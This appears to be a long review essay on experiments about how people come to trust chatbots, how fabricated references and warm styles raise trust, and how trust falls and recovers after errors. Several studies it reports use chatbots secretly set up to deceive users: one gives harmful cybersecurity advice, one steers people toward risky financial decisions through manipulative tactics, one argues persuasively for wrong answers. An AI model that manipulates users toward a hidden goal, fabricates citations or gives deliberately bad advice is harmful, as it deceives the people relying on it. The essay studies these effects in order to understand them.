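Someone who has seen the film can compare the chatbot's answer with their memory of it, but on many other subjects, users have little except an answer's appearance to judge it by. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested several features of that appearance with 4,927 people representative of American adults. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. Li and Aral also ran 11,372 searches across seven countries, and 49% of those phrased as questions returned an AI-written answer.

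Participants saw answers to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control affects crime. The researchers randomly presented the same information either as AI-generated or as ordinary search results. Participants rated each answer on five seven-point scales, including accuracy, completeness and bias. On average, they trusted the information less when they believed AI had produced it.

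Adding references to the AI answers significantly raised people's trust and their willingness to share the answer with a friend. Hallucinated, broken or otherwise invalid references had the same effect as valid ones. The citation-tracking study by Ding and colleagues showed that people rarely look at references, and a fake reference that nobody opens raises trust as much as a real one.

This is the most direct evidence that fabrication can raise trust, but it is about fabricated references. The researchers did not vary whether the text was true, so we can't say how much an invented citation would raise trust in a false statement compared with a true one. They also compared ratings of different answers in a single sitting, and a person may trust an answer more because it has references without trusting the chatbot more the next day. Finally, the researchers chose the questions. Someone who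 needs a reference for an essay or a court filing is more likely to look it up and find that it does not exist.

By contrast, showing people how certain the AI was lowered their trust. Li and Aral highlighted text in green where the model had high confidence and in orange where it had low confidence, and people trusted the highlighted answers less than plain ones. They conclude that marking uncertainty reduces trust whether the model's confidence is high or low. That is a little too strong, because participants saw either orange alone or orange and green together, never green alone. The orange passages may have lowered trust in the mixed answers even if the green ones raised it. Still, the result is a problem for designers, because answers that mark doubtful claims are more useful than answers that don't, but people trusted them less.

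People also trusted an answer more when it was labeled as helpful to most other users, and less when it was labeled as helpful to few. The percentages on the labels were random, between 65 and 95 for the positive label and between 5 and 35 for the negative one, so like the invented references, they gave no information about whether the answer was true.

Fluency may work in a similar way. In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) connect it with the halo effect, in which people notice one good quality and assume others. Someone who finds a chatbot articulate or polite may therefore also assume it is accurate. Their argument is conceptual and not based on an experiment. To test it, researchers could give people fluent and clumsy versions of the same false claim and see which they believed.

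There is more evidence on conversational style, which overlaps with fluency. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when it gave them misinformation.

### When people can check the answer

Most real users could look up a chatbot's claim, which might catch many errors that people miss in the laboratory. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Three of the answers were wrong, in random order. A button under the chatbot opened a Google search for the question, and people could use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

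The errors were ones a careful person could easily make. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot gave the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a genus of insects. For each question, the researchers had picked the most common misleading answer in the search results.

Whether people checked depended far more on the person than on the chatbot's answer. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited a non-AI website for every question and 63 never did. People were no more likely to visit one when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They did so more often when they thought the question would be hard for a chatbot, and less often if they trusted chatbots in general.

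However, people agreed with right answers more often than wrong ones, even though nobody pointed out an error. The statistical model that Yazan and colleagues fitted implies that a typical participant with the neutral chatbot agreed with around 70% of its right answers and a little under 45% of its wrong ones, a discernment of somewhat more than 25 points. Trust did not contribute to this discernment, because people who trusted chatbots more were more likely to agree with right and wrong answers alike. Their trust therefore helped them on the half of the questions that the chatbot answered correctly and hurt them on the rest.

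Looking at more ordinary websites did not make people significantly more accurate, probably because the wrong answers to the questions came from the same search results they would have looked at. A user who gets the same wrong answer from the chatbot and from the web has little chance of spotting it. People who consulted another AI source were more accurate, but this is a correlation, and they may differ from the rest in other ways.

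The researchers also randomly gave the chatbot one of two styles. The warm version opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot, but warmth had no significant effect on how often people checked. A pleasant manner may not always have this effect on agreement. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin studied chatbot etiquette using a difficult quiz and found that politeness made people less susceptible to hallucinations, though a chatbot can be polite without being as effusive as the warm version.

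Everyone met three wrong answers, but people were not significantly less likely to agree with the chatbot on later questions, or more likely to check its answers. Whether the chatbot's first answer was right or wrong made no significant difference either. But this is weak evidence that the errors had no effect, because the analysis adjusted for people's trust in chatbots, which the researchers measured only once, at the end, and for how hard people thought each question was for the chatbot. If a wrong first answer made someone more suspicious, it might well have changed both ratings, and adjusting for them would have hidden part of the effect.

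Yazan and colleagues asked about trust only once, so they can't show that it changed. They treat the score as a stable tendency that people brought to the experiment, but participants answered the trust question after seeing six chatbot answers, half of them wrong. The researchers also excluded people who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in less than five minutes. This was a reasonable way to remove participants who weren't trying, but some users outside the laboratory behave this way too. The remaining participants knew that an extension was recording their browsing, which may have encouraged them to check the answers more than usual.

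### When people go looking for faults

Nobody in the experiments so far had been told to look for errors, so inattention could explain these results. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave 254 Americans a tool for probing a generative AI chatbot and asked them to find out whether it produced problematic, questionable or unfair responses. Participants held 551 conversations, mostly on topics from their everyday lives, and could flag anything they thought was wrong.

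Participants often failed to find the problems they had expected. Afterward they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy, including some who had been skeptical at first. Those who started out with more trust were less likely to flag problems.

To some extent this is a sensible reaction. A person who looks for faults and finds none has some reason to trust the chatbot more, but how much more depends on how likely the search was to find them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot has a serious fault. Finding nothing should lower their estimate to about 17% if their questions would expose such a fault 80% of the time, but only to about 44% if they would expose it 20% of the time. Someone who overestimates how well their questions expose faults will therefore trust the chatbot too much.

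The participants' tests were probably closer to the second kind. In the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the "Charisma Trap" in Human-AI Interaction*, Tolsdorf says that ordinary users don't seem to know at first how to test a chatbot's limits systematically, and that this matters most for subtle harms such as implicit bias. Fabricated claims are similarly hard to notice because, unlike an offensive reply, a false date doesn't look wrong. Users who ask about familiar, everyday topics are also asking the kind of question that chatbots answer best.

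A weak search can't explain the whole result, though, because trust also rose among people who did find problems. Tolsdorf and colleagues suggest that participants judged the chatbot largely by its performance and usefulness, and treated its probabilistic output as deliberate and reasoned. A user who met one questionable reply among many helpful ones might well have ended up more impressed. If they had expected the chatbot to be worse than it was, their trust could even have become more accurate. To find out, researchers would need to know how many of the replies were faulty, and to compare these participants with others who used the same chatbot for the same length of time without looking for faults.

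## Experiments in which users learn that a claim was fabricated

People trust a chatbot less after learning that it fabricated an answer. In several experiments, their trust fell by about one point on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to follow the chatbot's advice seems to change less, and few researchers have tested whether they get better at spotting later false answers. Depending on the experiment, participants see a label on the answer, notice the error themselves, or hear about it from the researchers in a debriefing.

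### A label on the answer

In *GAI hallucinations and user dependence*, Liu, Jiang and Pang (2026) showed 546 people, most of them students, the same picture of a conversation with a generative AI system about the approval of a Chinese quantum-encryption standard. Half read that experts had verified the conversation as accurate, and half read that it contained false or fabricated information. In a pretest, 30 people rated their familiarity with the topic at 1.8 out of 7 on average, so participants probably had little besides these statements to help them judge the conversation's accuracy.

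| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Labeled accurate | Labeled hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in generative AI | 5.50 | 4.43 |
| Sense of control over its answers | 4.67 | 3.71 |
| Frustration | 2.51 | 4.25 |
| Doubts about relying on it | 2.92 | 5.14 |
| Dependence | 3.25 | 2.94 |

Trust differed by more than a point, but the loss of trust was probably smaller. No group saw the conversation without a label, and the experts' approval may have raised trust above its usual level. If an unlabeled group had averaged 5.0, for example, only about half of the difference would be a loss of trust.

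"Dependence" here means symptoms of problematic use, such as turning to AI to escape personal problems, struggling to cut down, or neglecting work or study, rather than reliance. Looking at a picture for about a minute is very unlikely to have changed such habits. More likely, people described their habits differently after reading about a hallucination, or the groups differed from the start. The researchers didn't measure dependence beforehand, and 78% of the group with the "accurate" label were students, compared with 63% of the other group.

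People who trusted AI less tended to report less dependence. But among people with similar levels of trust, control and frustration, those with more doubts about relying on AI reported slightly more dependence. Liu and colleagues suggest that some users have mixed feelings about a tool they still think they need. All the answers came from one questionnaire, so they can't show whether the doubts or the dependence came first.

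Because both groups read the same text, one of the two labels must have been wrong. Participants seem to have believed whichever one they saw. On a scale from 1 (no errors) to 7 (serious errors), they rated the text 6.26 when it was labeled hallucinated and 2.07 when it was labeled accurate. A mistaken warning can therefore make readers trust an accurate answer much less, at least on a subject they know nothing about.

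### Failures at the start or at the end

In *Believe in Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), Amaro, Barra and colleagues tested whether it matters when people see a chatbot fail. The study ran from January to April 2023 with 62 Italian students, about half of whom had never used ChatGPT. The students asked ChatGPT set questions and had the correct answers in front of them, so they could see when it was wrong.

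ChatGPT answered one set of questions correctly, including one about a character in Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed*. It failed on a second set, which included a puzzle about aquarium fish and questions about a character in a Rossini opera. A control group of 21 students asked only the first set. Another 20 asked the first set and then the second, so they saw the failures late. The remaining 21 started with the second set and saw the failures early.

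At the end, trust averaged 5.25 out of 7 in the control group, 4.99 among those who saw the failures late and 4.20 among those who saw them early. Trust was significantly lower in the early group than in either of the others. Satisfaction was also lowest in the early group, at 6.81 out of 10, compared with 8.30 in the late group and 8.14 in the control group.

The early group ended up more distrustful of ChatGPT than the late group, although both asked the same questions. Trust would have been the same in both groups if people had weighed all the answers equally, and lower in the late group if they had given more weight to recent answers, since that group had just watched ChatGPT fail. Amaro and colleagues attribute the result to a primacy effect, in which people remember best what they see first.

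The late group's trust was not significantly lower than the control group's, but late failures may still have reduced trust. With about 20 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of around 0.7 points or more. The control group also asked half as many questions as the other groups, so the failures were not the only difference between them.

The early group's loss of trust almost certainly went beyond ChatGPT's answers. Only one of the five items in the trust questionnaire was about trust in its results. Others were about whether it would help students do their job and whether it would protect their data. For the rating of results alone to account for the whole 1.05-point difference in the average, it would have had to be 5.25 points lower in the early group, on a scale from 1 to 7.

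Most people who catch a chatbot in an error today have already seen it give many good answers, so they are more like the late group. Among the 17 students in the early and late groups who had used ChatGPT before, median trust fell from 5 to 4.5, but the change was not significant. Some users still don't know that chatbots fabricate claims. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey that included an example of a hallucination, one respondent who seems not to have known this wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

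### Noticing bad advice without help

Outside the laboratory, users rarely have the correct answers beside them. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025), 15 people set up a simulated work laptop with the help of a cybersecurity chatbot. None worked in cybersecurity, and they thought they were testing how useful the chatbot was. It gave mostly sound advice on the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a version they had trained to give bad advice.

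The tasks involved passwords, a firewall, antivirus software, encryption and the automatic screen lock. The order of the tasks varied, so different people got bad advice on different topics. For example, the altered chatbot recommended passwords of three or four characters and claimed that modern practice no longer requires long ones.

Eight of the 15 participants followed all the bad advice they received, and four followed some of it. They completed 16 of the 30 tasks using bad advice. None reported suspecting that the researchers had tampered with the chatbot.

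Many did have doubts about the advice, though. After each task, participants rated how trustworthy the instructions were from 1 to 5, and the researchers classed them as trusting or distrusting the chatbot. They trusted the good version in 34 of 42 cases and the bad version in 11 of 28. (The gap is less precise than it looks, because for ratings of 3 the researchers decided partly by what the person had done.)

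Some people followed advice they distrusted. One participant who had never configured a firewall followed the instructions with "little confidence in their correctness". Another asked for reasons behind the password advice, found the replies unconvincing, and still followed it, combining the name of someone they knew with their pet's name. As in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people with no good answer of their own may follow a source they doubt.

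Whether people noticed the bad advice depended largely on what they already knew. Five of the six who received bad advice about the screen lock distrusted it, since the risk of leaving a work computer unlocked is obvious. Only two of six distrusted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once. The usual recommendation is to run one, but a second program sounds like it might catch what the first misses.

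Participants also judged the chatbot by whether its directions through the Windows menus were correct. One person's rating rose from 2 to 3 after the chatbot advised turning off the screen lock, apparently because it correctly described where to find the setting. The person could check the location immediately, but might never have seen the harm from changing the setting.

People would probably follow bad advice less often in everyday life than they did in this study, because participants were told to complete the tasks based on the chatbot's advice, had no internet access, and worked on a simulated laptop that held nothing of their own. The researchers revealed the deception at the end but did not ask for another trust rating, so the study did not measure how trust changed once participants knew.

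### Warnings during a conversation and a debriefing after it

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) compared live warnings with a debriefing in one experiment. In it, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot, based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had secret instructions to steer them toward something harmful, such as risky financial decisions.

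After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic, and participants could click to read about the tactic and the motive behind it. The other 250 saw an ordinary chat window. After the conversation, everyone rated the chatbot and its advice. The researchers then revealed the chatbot's hidden goal and asked people to rate the advice again.

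Before the debriefing, people without warnings had moved 15.3 points out of 100 toward the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for those with warnings. The warned group also rated the chatbot as less ethical (2.81 out of 7 against 4.59, or 0.85 standard deviations lower), less reliable (3.23 against 4.78, or 0.78 lower) and less capable (4.09 against 5.09, or 0.52 lower). The warnings lowered people's intention to act on the advice by 0.52 standard deviations, less than they lowered the ratings for ethics and reliability.

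These differences are all effects of the live warnings. After the debriefing, people rated the chatbot's advice again, but not its ethics, reliability or capability.

| Average rating of the advice, from 1 to 7 | No warnings, before debriefing | No warnings, after debriefing | Warnings, before debriefing | Warnings, after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
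| Well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Intend to act on it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

Among people who had seen no warnings, the debriefing lowered the accuracy rating by almost a point, but it lowered their intention to act on the advice by only 0.61 points. Even after learning the chatbot's goal, they rated the advice slightly more favorably on every measure than the warned group had before the debriefing.

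One likely reason is that the debriefing came after the chatbot had already persuaded them. People who already agree with advice tend to think it accurate, whatever they learn about its source. People who answer the same question twice within a few minutes may also stay close to their first answer. The warned group, by contrast, could see which phrases in the chatbot's replies were manipulative and argue back during the conversation.

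Some people did not argue back. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages from the warned group and found no resistance in 40.5% of them. People disputed what the chatbot said in 28.4% of the messages but challenged its motives in only 4.6%, and just 21 messages asked for sources or other proof. These figures understate how much people resisted after the warning, because roughly three of the eight messages in an average conversation came before it.

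Trust in AI assistants in general, which Costello and colleagues did not measure after their debriefing, also fell in both groups.

### Mistakes and manipulation

The drop in trust that Smith and colleagues measured is a poor estimate of what an ordinary hallucination would cause, because their chatbot had a hidden goal that worked against the user. An invented citation gives users reason to check the chatbot's other citations, but a hidden goal gives them reason to doubt even its true statements, which may have been selected to mislead them. The chatbot in the cybersecurity study was also sabotaged, but participants didn't know that, so their reactions are closer to those of someone who comes across an ordinary error.

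Researchers distinguish violations of competence, such as mistakes, from violations of integrity, such as dishonesty. The warnings affected how ethical people thought the manipulative chatbot was more than how capable they thought it was, which fits this distinction.

Users can mistake a chatbot's error for a deliberate lie. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and their favorite food. Drew repeated a common health misconception, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected it. One person who heard the correction from Dr. Kerry decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie to me".

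Belief in the false claim fell by about the same amount, between 2.6 and 3.0 points on a seven-point scale, whether the correction came from the chatbot Drew, a web page or Dr. Kerry. But people trusted Drew more when Drew made the correction (5.59 out of 7) than when the web page (4.76) or Dr. Kerry (4.79) did. Some of the people Drew corrected saw the correction as a sign of honesty, or as evidence that the chatbot was learning.

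Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction fixes an error without damaging a chatbot's credibility. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because they didn't measure trust before the error and had no group in which the error went uncorrected. Trust may have fallen in all three groups, but less when Drew made the correction. People in that group had also seen Drew give an accurate explanation, which is a reasonable ground for trusting it more. How much more would depend on how often Drew catches its own mistakes, which the experiment can't show because the researchers arranged the correction in advance.

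### Better judgment or general suspicion

People may trust a chatbot less after an error because they have become more discerning or only because they have become more suspicious. To find out which, researchers need to show people both true and false answers after they learn of an error, and compare their responses with those of people who have not learned of one.

The experiment with labels can't do this, because everyone read the same text. The Salerno study can't either, because students gave a single trust rating after all the questions. In the manipulation experiment, every participant talked with a manipulative chatbot. A comparison group that saw the same kind of warnings while talking with an honest chatbot would have shown whether the warnings also made people less likely to follow good advice.

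False alarms could be common in practice. Smith and colleagues took their tags from the chatbot's record of the tactics it was using, which an outside company would not have. When they had a language model look for the tactics in the text alone, it agreed with human judges at a level of 0.11 at best, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two human judges agreed only moderately with each other. If users believe mistaken warnings as readily as Liu and colleagues' participants did, an unreliable detector would lower their trust in sound advice.

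In the cybersecurity study, people trusted the version of the chatbot that gave good advice about twice as often as the version that gave bad advice. This difference came from what they already knew about computers, not from learning that the chatbot had been wrong. Catching one piece of bad advice didn't reliably help with the next. Two participants who distrusted the advice about the screen lock rated the chatbot higher on the next task, where it gave them bad advice about passwords. Two others became more distrustful from one piece of bad advice to the next, and one of them reported no longer "blindly following" the chatbot. There were too few people, and the topics differed too much, to establish a pattern.

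Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, came closer to testing discernment properly, although they didn't point out any errors. They showed people a hospital's discharge instructions next to a version written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half the participants, the AI version contained deliberate errors in important medical details, which they could find by comparing the two texts carefully.

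In both experiments, one with 338 students and one with 563 online workers, people trusted accurate texts more than inaccurate ones. In the second, each inaccurate text contained six errors, yet someone with average dependence on AI trusted the accurate text only 0.20 points more on a five-point scale. This gap shrank by 0.46 points for each additional point of dependence, so according to the statistical model, someone less than half a point above average would trust both versions equally. Dependence was self-reported and not randomly assigned, so it may not be the cause of the smaller gap. Putting critical passages in bold made no significant difference.

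Other research suggests that visible signs of error can help people choose which answers to rely on. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes work by Kim and colleagues in which a chatbot's explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies made them rely less on the wrong ones.

Researchers could combine these approaches by showing everyone a fabricated answer, revealing the fabrication to a randomly chosen half, and then comparing how well the two groups tell true answers from false ones in a new set.

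The result may depend on how people learn of the fabrication. People who see a claim labeled as fabricated learn that the chatbot can be wrong, but not how they could have found the error themselves. Someone who looks up a citation and finds that the paper doesn't exist has learned a way to check other citations.

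## Repeated errors in one session: how trust falls and recovers

In a long session, a user may meet several fabricated claims among many good answers. When people see the correct answer after each decision, which researchers call ground-truth feedback, they rely less over time on a chatbot that has often been wrong. Without this feedback, a chatbot can be wrong four times in a row and still be as persuasive as one that was right every time. Researchers have studied how trust recovers less than how it falls, and some of the evidence is weaker than it looks.

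### Five conversations with one adviser

In the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those again. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for one of the two options, true or false. The conversations were short, averaging just over a minute in the first experiment.

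In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the correct option all four times, twice or never, depending on the group. It agreed with each person's original answer twice and disagreed twice, so people could not judge its accuracy by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

| Experiment | Average confidence in own answer | Feedback | Switched, adviser always right before | Switched, half right | Switched, always wrong |
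|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third | 95% | Yes | 67% | no such group | 21% |
| Third | 95% | No | 38% | no such group | 48% |
| Fourth, chatbot | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | no such group |
| Fourth, human | 90% | Yes | 51% | 45% | no such group |

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. Their reliance rose with the adviser's past accuracy, although only the difference between the always-right and always-wrong advisers (95% versus 61%) was statistically significant. The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody saw the correct answers, and the effect of past accuracy disappeared.

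The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test of the chatbot's influence, because students who switched to its answer on the last question gave up a right answer they were confident in for a wrong one. With feedback, 67% followed the chatbot that had always been right and 21% followed the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, not a significant difference.

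Among people who had learned from feedback that the chatbot was reliable, 67% accepted its first false answer over their own correct one. Among people whose chatbot was equally accurate but who got no feedback, 38% did. Feedback protected people from a bad chatbot but seems to have made them more likely to accept the occasional error of a good one. Everyday use is closer to the case of a good chatbot that occasionally makes errors.

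About half the participants in the third experiment saw only a single line from an AI assistant naming the supposed correct answer, with no conversation. Far fewer people followed these hints (17%, compared with 42% for conversations), but the assistant's record still mattered when participants received feedback. With feedback, 25% followed the hint from the assistant that had always been right, and 6% followed the one that had always been wrong. People can therefore learn from a chatbot's record without building a rapport with it, and they may simply be learning whether its answers are a good guide.

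### Doubts that don't carry over

People learned quickly when they had feedback. In the first experiment, the share who switched their answer when the always-wrong chatbot disagreed with them fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. For the half-right chatbot, it fell from 77% to 54%. In the second experiment, without feedback, the share did not change systematically from one conversation to the next.

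The people without feedback still resisted many of the always-wrong chatbot's false answers in the second experiment. During the first four conversations, they switched in 83% of disagreements with the always-right chatbot and 53% of disagreements with the always-wrong one. Yet they trusted the always-wrong chatbot on the fifth question as much as everyone else did. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

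Their ratings at the end followed a similar pattern. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how often the chatbot was wrong, people without feedback gave the always-right chatbot 3.0 and the other two 4.0. With feedback, the ratings were 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6, in line with the chatbots' actual records. But in the first experiment, 61% of people switched to the always-wrong chatbot's answer even though it scored only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability.

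People also couldn't tell why the chatbot was wrong. With feedback, they rated two explanations for the always-wrong chatbot as about equally likely: that it had made mistakes (5.7) and that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9). The researchers had in fact told it to argue for the wrong answers.

### The role of prior confidence

The always-wrong chatbot was much more persuasive in the first experiment than in the third, largely because people are easier to persuade when they are less sure of their own answers. Participants had more or less guessed their answer to the last question in the first experiment.

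More confident people were also better at telling good advice from bad. Jones and colleagues combined the conversations in which the chatbot's record gave no clue to whether its current answer was true. In these, the chatbot was more persuasive when it argued for a true answer than for a false one, by about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident and about 17 points among people who were 90% confident. Most of this increase came from people who had been right to begin with. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, their predicted chance of giving in fell from 82% to 60%, compared with a fall from 83% to 77% for people who had been wrong.

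People resisted false answers best when they already knew the right one, which is when they least need a chatbot. Their confidence was also a poor guide to what they knew. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their original answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. That error rate would be lower for everyday questions, because the researchers chose questions that people often get wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade about it, but those who said they enjoyed thinking hard were slightly harder to persuade.

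The experiments probably exaggerate how easily a chatbot can talk people out of an answer, because participants earned nothing for being right, and even ten cents per question made people more careful in the film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. But the instructions warned participants that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically, which is more warning than most chatbot users get during a conversation.

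### Chatbots compared with human advisers

In the fourth experiment, adults recruited online discussed the questions with either GPT-5 or another participant. The adviser was right either every time or half the time, and everyone got feedback. Over all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them from the start, people ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, people who disagreed with the adviser switched to the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and to the human's 50% of the time.

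The adviser's record strongly affected whether people followed a chatbot but had almost no effect on whether they followed a human. In the last conversation, 90% of people followed the chatbot that had always been right and 55% followed the one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which is not a significant difference. This partly fits algorithm aversion, since errors reduced how often people followed the chatbot more than how often they followed the human. But people still followed a chatbot that had made two errors in four conversations about as often as a human with a perfect record.

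The human advisers were not experts, however. They were other participants, and in about half the conversations the researchers assigned them to argue for an answer they had not chosen themselves. Their typical message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for the chatbot. Even when they argued for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, while GPT-5 did so in about 5%. One said that helium lets a balloon "defy gravity". A run of correct answers is less impressive when the reasons are wrong, which may be why a good record helped the human advisers so little. The comparison doesn't show that people would believe a chatbot over a doctor or a teacher.

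### After the errors stop

In these experiments the adviser had no chance to regain trust. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied what happens when a system goes wrong for a while and then works properly again. Participants judged 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system. The questions had fictional premises, so participants could not know or look up the answers, and the only useful clue was the system's stated confidence. They decided whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned the result.

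In normal rounds the system was right 70% of the time. It reported confidence of 45–85% when it was right and 20–55% when it was wrong, so people could learn to use the reported confidence to judge its answers. One group saw only normal rounds. Another saw ten normal rounds, then five wrong answers with reported confidence of 70–100%, then 45 more normal rounds. The second group bet about 5 cents per round on average, compared with 7 cents in the first. A comparison of each person's own bets before and after the errors showed a fall of 1.4 cents.

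The researchers also varied the number of confidently wrong answers.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet, up to round 40 | Average bet, after round 40 | Correct decisions, up to round 40 | Correct decisions, after round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
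| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single error did not lower bets significantly, and after about five errors, more errors made little difference. After nine errors, people's decisions improved from 72% correct to 84%, but their bets barely rose. They had largely relearned how to read the system's confidence but were still reluctant to bet on the system.

That caution cost people money. Wins and losses were the same size for a given bet, so anyone who thought their decision was more likely right than wrong would earn the most on average by betting the full 10 cents. After five errors, people earned about 4.0 cents a round, compared with 5.3 cents for people who had seen none.

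When the researchers mixed math and trivia questions and put the errors in only one type, bets fell by 0.94 cents for that type and 0.53 cents for the other. People were betting on their own decisions, including decisions that the system was wrong, so the bets measure trust in the confidence score more than in the answers. Five errors in a row is also unusual for a chatbot. The sessions averaged 6.7 minutes, which is too short to measure what happens over days or weeks.

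Feedback can make people rely more on an AI without making their decisions much better. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Showing people what each couple had decided made them give the AI's advice more weight, and did so more reliably than explaining how the AI worked. But their predictions hardly improved. Some people adjusted their predictions past the AI's figure, and others moved away from it.

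In an exploratory analysis, Ahn and colleagues found that people who had followed the AI, and then saw that their own first guess had been better, trusted it significantly less on later couples and often went against its advice. Some of this was probably an overreaction, because the outcome of a single date is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. If an AI correctly gives couples a 30% chance of a second date, about three in ten will have one, and the forecast will look wrong each time. A wrong answer to a physics question is much stronger evidence against the source.

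### Do good answers restore trust?

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, report that repeated errors lower trust more than a single error does. They had 205 people rate their trust in 40 AI answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Thirty of the answers were wrong, and each came with an explanation written to make it convincing. After ten "detected" wrong answers in a row, the next rating averaged nearly 2.0, compared with 4.1 after one. After ten good answers in a row, it averaged more than 5.8, compared with 4.2 after one.

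The researchers defined these runs by people's own ratings, though, counting 1–3 as detecting an error and 5–7 as not detecting one. Someone who has just given ten low ratings is probably distrustful and will probably give another low rating whatever comes next. The same goes for trusting people and high ratings.

The runs of ten seemingly good answers must have included many wrong answers that participants believed. Only ten of the 40 answers were correct, and the order was random, so all ten would appear in a row for about one participant in 27 million. The runs show that some people consistently give high ratings, but they provide little evidence about whether accurate answers repair trust.

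Two other results from the study are more informative. People's trust in an answer was practically the same whether the previous answer was right or wrong. Over the whole sequence, in which three quarters of the answers were wrong, trust fell by an estimated 0.005 points per answer, or only about 0.2 points in total. The procedure did not include telling participants which answers were wrong, so this fits what Jones and colleagues found without feedback. Trust in AI as a whole barely changed, with 10.1% of participants moving from "somewhat trust" to "neutral" and 10.9% moving the other way.

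A study of robots provides better evidence of recovery, although its robot refused to help rather than saying something false. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game of about 20 minutes with a robot teammate and rated their trust in it from 1 to 10 at nine points. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with a fire and came back 30 seconds later. Half the players saw only the message "I'm busy." The robot told the others that it first had to help someone leave the building.

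Trust fell by a similar amount in both groups, from 8.1 to 4.3 without the explanation and from 8.0 to 4.7 with it. The explanation's benefit appeared later, when the robot went back to helping as before. By the end, trust had recovered to 7.9 among players who had received the explanation, but only to 6.2 among the rest.

The size of this benefit is uncertain because each group had only 19 people. The robot also had a good excuse, whereas a chatbot that has invented a citation has none. An explanation might still help if users can learn from it when to expect errors, for instance when the chatbot cannot open a web page. If the explanation only makes users feel better about the chatbot, trust will return without any improvement in accuracy.

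### How far one error should move trust

To judge whether people overreact, we need some idea of how much an error ought to matter. One approach treats trust as a running estimate of how often the system is right. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, used a model of this kind, based on Bayesian statistics, to predict people's trust in drones. In its simplest form, it is

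trust = s / (s + f)

where s is the number of right answers the user has counted so far and f is the number of wrong ones. These counts can include evidence from elsewhere. Someone who has never used a particular chatbot but has heard good things about it might start as if they had already seen a few right answers.

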